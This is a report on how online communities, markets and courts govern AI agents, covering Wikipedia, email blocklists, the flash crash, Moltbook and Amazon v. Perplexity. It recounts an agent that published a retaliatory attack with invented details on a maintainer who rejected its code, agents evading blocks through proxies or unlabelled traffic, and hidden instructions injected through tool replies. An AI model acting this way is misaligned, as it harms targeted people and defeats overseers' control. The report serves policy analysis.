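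The bot policy already had a sensible rule that covered part of this problem. Operators are not supposed to use a bot's account to discuss the bot, so a person has to answer for it and can bring any appeal. Following that rule would also have made it clearer whether the complaint came from the agent or its operator. The agent also wrote blog posts about its treatment, but its operator told reporters that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, according to Gizmodo.

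A less cooperative agent is harder to govern. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used proxies that made its traffic look like that of home internet users. They blocked its account, but nobody had identified the person or organization behind it. An agent that edits slowly and never discloses that it is an AI could avoid most of the attention that led to these two blocks.

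Editors have therefore made rules about the writing itself. Since August 2025 they have been able to delete some AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists signs that justify such a deletion, such as references to works that do not exist. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 editors also banned generated content from existing articles. The previous guideline had only prohibited using a language model to write a new article from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing or to help with translation.

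The new guideline has no scale of penalties. Repeated misuse counts as disruptive editing, which can bring a temporary suspension (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some monitoring is now automatic. A filter introduced in December 2025 looks for possible AI text, and since September 2026 the editing software has warned people who paste text with traces of a major chatbot. These tools should catch careless people more often than agents built to avoid detection.

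Agents can also cause trouble without publishing anything. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on an investigation that the foundation released in October 2026. The investigation attributed several unapproved attempts to edit pages to OpenAI's agents, including attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment. The foundation wants agents to be easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. It can decide who edits Wikipedia but cannot make an outside company label its agents.

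### How email keeps order without an arbiter

Anyone can run a mail server, and each operator decides whose messages to accept. To save effort, many use a blocklist, a list of internet addresses that its keeper considers sources of spam. The receiving server looks up the sending server's address and can refuse the message if the address is listed. List-keepers gather evidence partly through "spam traps", email addresses that nobody uses and that should therefore receive no legitimate mail.

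An email blocklist is similar to the law merchant in that its keeper records offenders but cannot block their messages. Thousands of mail servers that use the list can still cut a sender off from much of the world. Unlike Milgrom's traders, the servers' operators have a direct reason to check the list, because it reduces the spam they receive.

A mail server that is unsure about a sender can also refuse a message temporarily, which signals the sending server to try again later. Legitimate servers keep the message and retry, usually for several days, so the recipient eventually gets it. Simple spam programs often gave up after one attempt. Large mail providers also limit how much they accept from an unfamiliar address until it has built up a good record. Honest newcomers therefore get worse treatment at first, much as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model.

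Google used the same approach when it introduced stricter rules for bulk senders to Gmail in 2024. From February, it temporarily refused a small share of the messages that broke the rules. In April, it began rejecting some outright, and it then raised the share. The early refusals gave honest businesses time to fix their settings without losing much mail. Marketplaces could likewise delay a few of a malfunctioning agent's orders before suspending its account.

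Mistakes are inevitable, partly because many customers of a hosting company may share one address, so an innocent business can have its mail blocked because of another customer's spam. The usual remedy is to fix the problem and ask the list-keeper to remove the entry. Some list-keepers remove entries automatically, while others deal only with the network provider responsible for the address. A sender can also move to another provider or ask individual recipients to make an exception.

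A sender cannot appeal a list-keeper's refusal to any higher body. Competition gives some protection, since mail administrators can stop using a list that blocks too much legitimate mail. But recipients choose which list to use, so a wrongly blocked sender cannot switch to another. Exploited members in the model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could leave their centre, whereas the sender can only hope that enough recipients complain or stop using the list.

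List-keepers can also put pressure on people who are not spammers. In 2007 Spamhaus, one of the largest, asked the registry for Austrian domain names to suspend several names that criminals were using to imitate banks. The registry replied that Austrian law did not allow it to suspend them without proof that the owners had registered under false identities. Spamhaus then added the registry's mail server to its list for several days. Each side had a reasonable case under its own rules, and there was no authority both accepted that could settle the dispute.

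### A court order against a foreign list-keeper

A court can sometimes hear such a dispute, as in *e360 Insight v. Spamhaus*. In 2006 e360, an Illinois marketing company, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, which was based in London, first defended the case, then withdrew, arguing that an American court had no authority over it. The judge ruled for e360 by default, awarded it $11.7 million, and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing it.

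Spamhaus ignored the order. e360 then asked the judge to have Spamhaus's internet domain suspended, which would have required cooperation only from organisations within an American court's jurisdiction. The judge refused because suspension would also have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful work. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2007 but told the judge to reconsider the damages and the order. The judge reduced the award to $27,002, and in 2011 the appeals court cut it to $3 because e360 had failed to prove its losses properly.

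The case took five years, longer than e360 stayed in business. For most senders, a foreign list-keeper's decision is final in practice. But the proposal to suspend the domain shows that a court may still have power over someone the defendant depends on. A court could be unable to reach an AI agent's principal but still able to reach its payment provider or hosting company.

### The banks behind the spam

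Losing their income usually hurts spammers more than losing an address. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) collected three months of spam, traced the web addresses and servers behind the advertised shops, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks processed the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study.

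Replacing a blocked web address costs a spammer a few dollars and takes minutes. Finding a new bank to process card payments for an illegal shop takes much longer, and few banks are willing. Banks also need the card networks' permission to handle card payments, and a network can punish a bank that breaks its rules. A few intermediaries could therefore enforce rules against spammers that thousands of mail servers could not enforce. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that when brand owners bought counterfeit goods and reported the sellers' banks to the card networks, many of the sellers could no longer take card payments.

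The method works only where the cheat needs a payment that an intermediary can see. It does little against spam that steals passwords or spreads false news, and sellers may turn to cryptocurrency. Intermediaries can also use their power over payments for other purposes. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted the organisation of anything. Because intermediaries can enforce bad rules as well as good ones, the people they cut off need a way to appeal.

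### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges are subject to far more formal authority, but software still acted faster than that authority could respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The timeline below follows the joint report published that September by the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

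| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | In an already nervous market, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms that had bought some of the contracts began selling too. The price fell about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%. |
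| 2:45:28 | Software at the Chicago exchange where the contracts traded paused the market for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares were still falling. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares had returned to more normal prices. |

The fund's program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the high-speed firms rapidly traded contracts among themselves, the volume rose and the program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. Each program followed its instructions, and together they drove the price down.

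The pause gave buyers time to return, and regulators credited it with easing the pressure to sell. But this is a single case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. It applied only to the contracts in Chicago, so it could not directly stop the fall in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange also automatically slowed trading in some shares, while other exchanges kept trading them. When one market pauses or slows trading, orders can move to another with fewer buyers.

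Monitoring and sanctions took much longer than the crash. Regulators had no single record of every order and needed almost five months to reconstruct what had happened. British police did not arrest Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose deceptive orders prosecutors linked to the crash, until 2015. He pleaded guilty the next year.

The exchanges decided the same day to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the levels just before the collapse, more than 20,000 in all. A sale at 59% below the earlier price still stood. The cutoff was arbitrary, but every exchange applied it, and the quick decision let everyone know before the market reopened which trades would stand.

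### Price bands and their side effects

From 2013 the exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares under an SEC-approved plan. For most of the day, shares in most large companies must trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange, so orders can no longer be sent to one that is still trading.

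Bands can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose value depends on the prices of other shares. The pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth, which may have delayed the recovery. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before they were locked in, and the authorities then withdrew it.

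A price limit may also fail to stop a malfunction. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The orders were spread over 154 stocks, most of which never moved far enough to trigger a trading pause. A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked better than a limit on prices.

### Delays, clearance periods and halts for AI agents

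Agent markets could borrow all these tools. The simplest is a mandatory delay, such as a minimum time between an agent's orders. Some exchanges already delay orders slightly. IEX, an American exchange, sends them through a coil of cable that adds 350 millionths of a second. In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then trade them all at one price, so that being slightly faster would bring no advantage. These delays can reduce the race for speed between computers, but they are far too short for a person to intervene.

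A delay long enough for human review would be closer to Wikipedia's speed limit. A ten-minute wait wouldn't hurt someone buying a sewing-machine motor, but it could leave a stranded traveller without the last seat on a flight. Wikipedia exempts urgent tasks, such as undoing vandalism, once people have approved them. A marketplace would also have to apply the limit to each principal rather than each account.

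A clearance period would let agents agree on deals at full speed but make each deal final only after a set time. If software detects cheating within a minute and deals take an hour to clear, the marketplace can cancel the pending deals before the cheating agent gains anything. A smaller penalty is then enough to deter a fast agent. A clearance period is also less disruptive than a delay, since a traveller can still reserve a seat immediately.

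The main cost is working capital. An agent that buys and resells goods 20 times a day with the same £1,000 would need about £20,000 to do the same business with a one-day clearance period. The repairer in Porto, who sells a few motors a month, would hardly notice the wait. Cancelling a deal is also harder if the buyer has already promised the goods to someone else, because somebody would have to decide which later deals to undo, as the exchanges did with their 60% line.

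Halts would be harder to design for agents than for shares. A share has one price that everyone can watch, but a marketplace for used parts would have to look for other signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in cancelled orders or complaints. Competitors could then stop a rival's trade by sending complaints under false identities. Halting only one principal's agents, or only the agents running a faulty version of some software, would do less damage than closing the whole market.

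The most ambitious idea is to halt agents across platforms. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants this containment to be automatic, but somebody would need the authority to order it. American exchanges share a regulator that can require them all to stop trading. A national regulator could order marketplaces in its own country to halt, but agents could continue trading elsewhere. Reid and colleagues observe that in open environments the available controls shift from the organisation that deploys an agent towards public infrastructure and collective action, which are beyond that organisation's reach.

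Marketplaces could agree to halt together, though each would lose business if it stopped while others stayed open. Like West Basin's interim agreement, theirs could take effect only once marketplaces with most of the trade had signed. They would still have to decide in advance who could call a halt, how long it could last without review, and who would compensate honest traders for a false alarm.

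Payment companies could block payments without every marketplace's consent, much as banks did with shops advertised by spam. Developers of AI models might be able to stop agents even faster, since most leading agents depend on a few families of models. But either could also shut down legitimate business in many countries at once, by mistake or under political pressure. Developers could not stop agents running on models that the agents' owners had downloaded. Any halt that relies on the agent's own software can fail, as it did with TomWikiAssist, whose operator apparently changed the code.

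## AI agents observed on the open internet

Wikipedia's editors could block TomWikiAssist because it had to edit on their site, but an agent refused on one site can respond on another. The best-documented example concerns matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh describes what happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts from February 2026. He is one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers and was the agent's target, so this is mainly one side's account, although much of what happened is on the public record.

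### A rejected contribution

Matplotlib's maintainers had been receiving a growing amount of poor code from people using AI, so they made a rule that every contribution must have a human behind it who can show that they understand the changes.

In February an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers. Shambaugh had already worked out the solution, and he had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to code it, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to justify the change, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

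The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. It also posted a link in matplotlib's public discussion, as Willison (2026) recounts. It later apologised in that discussion and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

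Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw about the attack sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect; the agent's owner, by contrast, was still unknown.

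### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but didn't shut it down.

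A short text file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human posed as an agent at 5%. His best evidence is that the account was active on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours in. Software was very likely doing the posting, but the operator could have sent it a message during those eight hours. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an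 owner could also easily prompt it to. Either way, the operator had told the agent to answer people without asking first, and could have stopped it at any time.

### Who could have stopped it

Several authorities had some power over the agent.

| Authority | What it could do | What it did, as far as Shambaugh reports |
|---|---|---|
| The matplotlib project | Reject the code and exclude the account from its discussions | Closed the request and explained the rule |
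| GitHub | Suspend the account, remove the blog, and check who had registered | No reported action against the account |
| The companies whose models the agent used | Refuse to write the attack or cut off the customer | Nothing known |
| The host of the agent's virtual machine | Shut the machine down | Nothing known, and nobody outside knew where it was |
| A court | Order GitHub to disclose its records, and award damages | No reported lawsuit |

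GitHub had the most practical power because it hosted the agent's account and, as the blog's address shows, the attack itself. Its terms allow automated accounts only if a human accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does, so on paper a human was accountable for the agent from the start. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record and the operator to shut the agent down. The account soon became inactive, but he does not say who was responsible.

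Going to court would have been slower. In the United States, someone can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order a website to hand over its records on an account. Shambaugh might have obtained only a disposable email address this way. He would also have had to show that the operator was at fault for a post the operator claimed not to have read. Telling an agent to respond without asking looks careless, but a lawsuit over one blog post could easily cost more than it recovered.

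Monitoring worked well, since Shambaugh recognised the agent almost at once and applied a published rule. The problem afterwards was retaliation, which had discouraged punishment in Nikiforakis's experiment. Shambaugh was more exposed than the players in that experiment, because his name was public and the agent's operator was anonymous. Retaliating also cost the players money, whereas an agent can write a thousand words about a volunteer for almost nothing. Projects could reduce this risk by having a group account announce rejections, much as Valencia's farmers left punishment to elected officials.

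The operator came forward only after the story drew a lot of attention. Publicity also got the Moneta Water Company to comply, but its neighbours knew its identity and could have sued it. Most people an agent attacks will not have Shambaugh's audience. He also points out that no central authority can switch such agents off, because the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

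### How many people were on Moltbook

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, soon after it started. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that 17,000 people were behind the site's more than 1.5 million agents. Wiz's researchers began browsing the site in late January 2026 and within minutes found a key that opened its entire database. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

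Anyone could register huge numbers of agents on Moltbook with a few lines of code, because the site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered. A human could also post as an agent, since Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. The figure of 17,000 owners counts accounts, and joining required only an unverified X account, so the number of people may be lower. The average of 88 agents per owner is also a poor guide to the typical owner, because a few people running a registration program could have created most of the agents.

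Moltbook's members could vote posts up or down, which gave each agent a reputation score called karma. One well-known agent had a score of 502,223 and 18 followers. Moltbook's database contained every agent's access token, a code that works like a password, so anyone who found the database could have taken over the most respected accounts and gained the trust that other agents placed in them. They could also have changed existing posts to include instructions for the thousands of agents that read them.

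Moltbook's team fixed these security holes a little over three hours after Wiz contacted them. Several days later, when the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, Wiz's head of threat exposure told Fortune (2026) that there was still no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

The site remained busy, but it had far fewer participants than registered accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. In many ways the activity resembled that of a human forum, with a few very popular posts and interest that faded over time. One difference was that larger discussions received fewer upvotes relative to their size.

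It is difficult to say how much of this behaviour came from agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though it is unclear whether that includes people who told their agents what to write. People usually use false identities to make one party look like many, but on Moltbook they also used them to pass as agents. This matters if a person can escape blame for a post by attributing it to an agent.

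### Tools that AI helps to write

Agents also depend on shared tools, such as programs that let them search a shop, send an email or move money. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called a server, and anyone's agent can then use them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

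| What Stein measured | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Share of tool use that went to tools that change something, such as a file or an account | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |

In the first row, Stein counts any server that shows signs of AI assistance, including those that a person designed and an AI tool helped to code, so the row does not mean that agents now build most tools on their own. About 69% of these servers involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally labels its contributions, so some of the increase may come from a switch to an AI tool that is easier to detect. Even so, a tenfold rise in 13 months is too large to dismiss. AI help removes a limit on how many tools people can produce, and reviewers can't increase their own work in a similar way unless they use AI too.

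The second row is based on downloads, which do not show whether an agent used the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, and most of the tools that could change something were for tasks of medium importance, such as editing files. However, Stein found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions, where a mistake can be impossible to undo.

A bad tool can affect people who have never dealt with one another. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could add hidden instructions to the replies of a popular tool. Some agents would obey the instructions, while others would include them in summaries sent to agents at other companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so that an agent can check where a tool came from, and that directories remove dangerous tools quickly. Signing would not protect against a dishonest publisher,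 because a signature can only show that nobody has altered a tool since its publisher released it.

Stein's work also suggests that outsiders can do useful monitoring without anyone's permission. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar was published in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI. Stein tested a similar early-warning method for financial tools with British financial authorities. Such monitoring covers only public tools, so it would miss any that a company or criminal keeps private.

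### What the open internet lacks

The gaps on Moltbook came partly from one team's rushed work. Reid and colleagues find the same gaps across open environments, where no operator has the authority to fix them for everyone.

No widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but a credential is only as trustworthy as the body that issues it. A commercial platform has a reason to issue identities to its own agents, but nobody has a similar reason to issue them to agents like MJ Rathbun, which run on their owners' machines. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free and now nearly universal service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. They think a standards body with government funding might provide a similar service for agents, but none has taken on the job.

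Cancelling an identity is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but an agent that runs for months then has to keep renewing them. If renewal depends on one company, that company can shut the agent out by not renewing its credentials.

Reputation systems have two weaknesses. One person can create many agents that praise each other, and language models that summarise reviews tend to give praise more weight than criticism. According to Reid and colleagues, no working system solves both problems. They want reputation systems to reward people for reporting bad experiences and to let outsiders audit the scores. But these rewards would also attract false complaints, so the remedy would need reliable identities too. If identities are easy to replace, a cheat can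 escape a bad record however good the reviews are.

Nobody can monitor the whole population. A marketplace can look for suspicious patterns among its own traders, but in an open environment participants interact without a platform between them. Organisations could pool what they see, although methods for doing this are at an early stage. The lack of a shared operator also makes halts across platforms hard to arrange.

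In AI Village, a project in which agents from leading developers have worked together for more than a year, the agents set up a public page where outside agents could find and contact them. They revised the page's conventions when other agents had trouble using it, and they registered themselves in several directories. This is a small example of participants making their own rules without a coordinator, but the agents involved were friendly and had nothing to gain by cheating. Willison notes that in December the project's agents had bothered prominent programmers with time-wasting "acts of kindness".

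### How an agent can sign its requests

One part of the missing infrastructure, a way for websites to identify bots, is fairly well advanced. Websites have traditionally recognised bots by a line of text that each bot sends about itself, which anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth replaces this text with a cryptographic signature.

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key checks them.
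2. The operator publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
3. The agent signs each request with the private key and tells the receiving site where to find the public one.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out a design for signing automated web requests in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Both companies handle a great deal of web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still a draft in September. A companion draft would also let operators publish a card stating who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect from it. Sites could then monitor an agent with little effort by checking whether it exceeds its stated rate.

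Signatures would have prevented part of the damage at Moltbook, because the site would have stored only public keys, which are useless for impersonation, and each owner would have kept the private key. But signatures would not have reduced the number of agents, because one owner can sign for a million of them.

A valid signature proves that a request came from someone who controls a particular key, but it doesn't reveal that person's name or whether they are honest. In the Leeds purchase, it would probably identify the company that runs the shopping agent, not the woman who wanted the motor. The marketplace would still need the company's help to find out what she had asked for.

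Web Bot Auth identifies only agents whose operators choose to sign. An agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass for its owner, and an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to let it. Websites could refuse unsigned automated traffic only if they could recognise it. Because anyone can buy a web address and publish a key, sites may learn to trust only signatures from large, familiar companies, and signing would then not help a hobbyist's honest agent. Sites could also use signatures to exclude agents they regard as competitors, which gives some operators a reason to resist identification. Amazon met this resistance when it demanded that a shopping agent identify itself.

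A signature would have added little in the case of MJ Rathbun, because GitHub already identified the account that was posting. Shambaugh lacked a person who would take responsibility for the account.

### Should every agent lead back to a person?

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce all this. Reid and colleagues also suggest tying each agent to a human principal, with at most one basic credential per person, so that others can see when many agents have the same owner.

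The main objection to such a link is that it exposes the person as well as the agent. People may soon use agents for much of their reading, shopping and writing. If every request carried a lasting identifier, websites could combine their records and learn about someone's illness, debts or politics. People who would have looked for legal advice or criticised their government anonymously might decide not to. A central register would also attract thieves. Moltbook asked for very little information, and its database still exposed 35,000 email addresses.

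Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He also let the operator contact him anonymously. If the operator's name had been public, strangers might have punished the operator far more harshly than a court would for one blog post.

One partial solution is for an agent to use a pseudonym while an issuer keeps the real name of the agent's operator and discloses it only under a court order. Wikipedia already accepts something similar, since a bot's operator must be accountable through an account but need not publish a legal name. However, a government could pressure the issuer to reveal the name, or a hacker could steal it. If the issuer is abroad, a victim may also be unable to afford a case in a court that has power over it.

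Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier avoids some of this by giving its holder a separate name in each setting. But a cheat expelled from one marketplace can start afresh in another, because the separation that protects honest people also stops bad records from following anyone. Wider settings would make sanctions more effective but also make tracking easier, and no cryptographic method can determine how wide they should be.

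Any limit of one credential per person also has to work even when some people sell or lend theirs. Checks that rely on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards exclude people who lack them, and Reid and colleagues doubt that such checks can easily be extended to everyone.

Requiring less identification from agents when less is at stake would help. An agent that only reads public pages, at a reasonable speed, could remain anonymous, as human readers mostly are. One that sells goods could leave a deposit, which would give a victim some compensation without revealing a name. Stronger identification would make sense for agents that borrow money or take on obligations larger than any deposit they could afford. Published attacks on people are the hardest case, because anonymous criticism is valuable and harm to someone's reputation has no obvious price. A site could let an agent publish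 them under a pseudonym as long as its operator had a working contact address and answered complaints within a day or two. If nobody replied, the site could hide the post.

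## The court case over AI shopping agents on Amazon

Amazon wants AI shopping agents to identify themselves and to stay off its site if it refuses them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes an agent that does neither. Their lawsuit documents in detail how overlapping authorities disagreed about one agent. Amazon's customers let the agent into their accounts, but Amazon forbade it. A federal district court sided with Amazon, but an appeals court did not.

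### How the dispute reached the courts

The agent is an optional part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser, and the courts call it the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, and it objected again once the Assistant was shopping there, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Perplexity chose not to show when the Assistant was active in the user-agent string, the text a browser or bot uses to identify itself. That label would have let Amazon block the agent, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to withhold it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), neither Amazon's technical blocks nor its cease-and-desist letter kept the Assistant out.

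| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal district court for northern California. |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on, but delayed the order for a week. |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order. |
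| 11 June | Three judges heard the appeal. |
| 4 August | They cancelled the order and sent the case back to the district court. |
| 18 August | Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. |
| 10 September | The appeals court refused. |
| 20 September | Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. |
| 21 September | Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. |

Chesney's order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put it on hold for the length of the appeal. The order would also have made Perplexity destroy the data it had obtained from Amazon through the agent, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

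### The anti-hacking law

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal federal law against hacking, which carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and that by doing so it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

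Chesney thought the question was close. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. As an article on Mondaq explains, that decision let a platform withdraw an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, so on this reading the consent of Amazon's customers made no difference.

### Who enters Amazon's computers

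The appeal turned on how the Assistant works.

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for the next step.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

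The Assistant cannot work without Perplexity's servers, but those servers never communicate with Amazon's. The judges wrote that the clearest account of this came from EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

Judge Milan Smith interpreted "access" as entering a computer system, as the Supreme Court had in 2021. The Act punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, which covers people and companies, and he treated the Assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. The judges thought that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They did not apply *Power Ventures* because it was mostly about authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook's servers.

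The judges also relied on the rule that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking that law, its users might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop through an AI browser.

This is persuasive as an account of hacking but less informative about who controls the agent. The user sets the task, and Perplexity's servers determine the steps. Amazon therefore argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. According to ZwillGen, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might instead be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

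Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. That part of the ruling is easier to dispute, because the California law also covers anyone who causes access to a computer without permission, and Perplexity's instructions arguably cause such access.

The judges were not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm either. Amazon said the Assistant might miss the best product or price, and the judges replied that shoppers would blame the agent they had chosen to use. But shoppers may not notice that they got a worse deal. The employees in Anthropic's office market hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

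### How narrow the ruling is

The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Its opinion interprets "access" in two laws, for one product, on the evidence available before any trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might change if a developer had more control over its agent, or if the developer's own servers contacted the website.

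A developer therefore risks liability under the Act if it runs the browser on its own machines, but probably avoids liability if the browser runs on the customer's computer. WSGR Data Advisor so advises developers to avoid direct connections to other companies' sites. But agents run in these two ways could place identical orders, and a seller would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects judges to look closely at how much each developer does for its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs. He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. If so, a developer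 can lose under other laws even when its customers operate the tool.

### What platforms can still do

In a footnote, the judges said their ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray and WSGR Data Advisor list several claims that the ruling leaves open.

| Claim | What a platform might argue |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Someone who accepted the terms of service broke them by using an agent. |
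| Tortious interference | The developer led customers to break their agreement with the platform. |
| Trespass to chattels | The agent interfered with the platform's servers, which are its property. |
| Unfair competition | The developer gained business by unfair or unlawful means. |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The developer got around a technical lock that protects copyrighted material. |

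Contract claims can succeed where the anti-hacking law fails. LinkedIn invoked the Act to stop hiQ Labs from copying public profiles, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against LinkedIn. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case lasted more than five years. Ropes & Gray report that it ended in December 2022, when both sides agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

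Amazon's most obvious contracts, though, are with its customers. It could close the account of anyone who shops through an unlabelled agent, but it would then lose a customer who cannot make Perplexity add a label. Closing accounts would pressure Perplexity only if enough customers gave up the agent.

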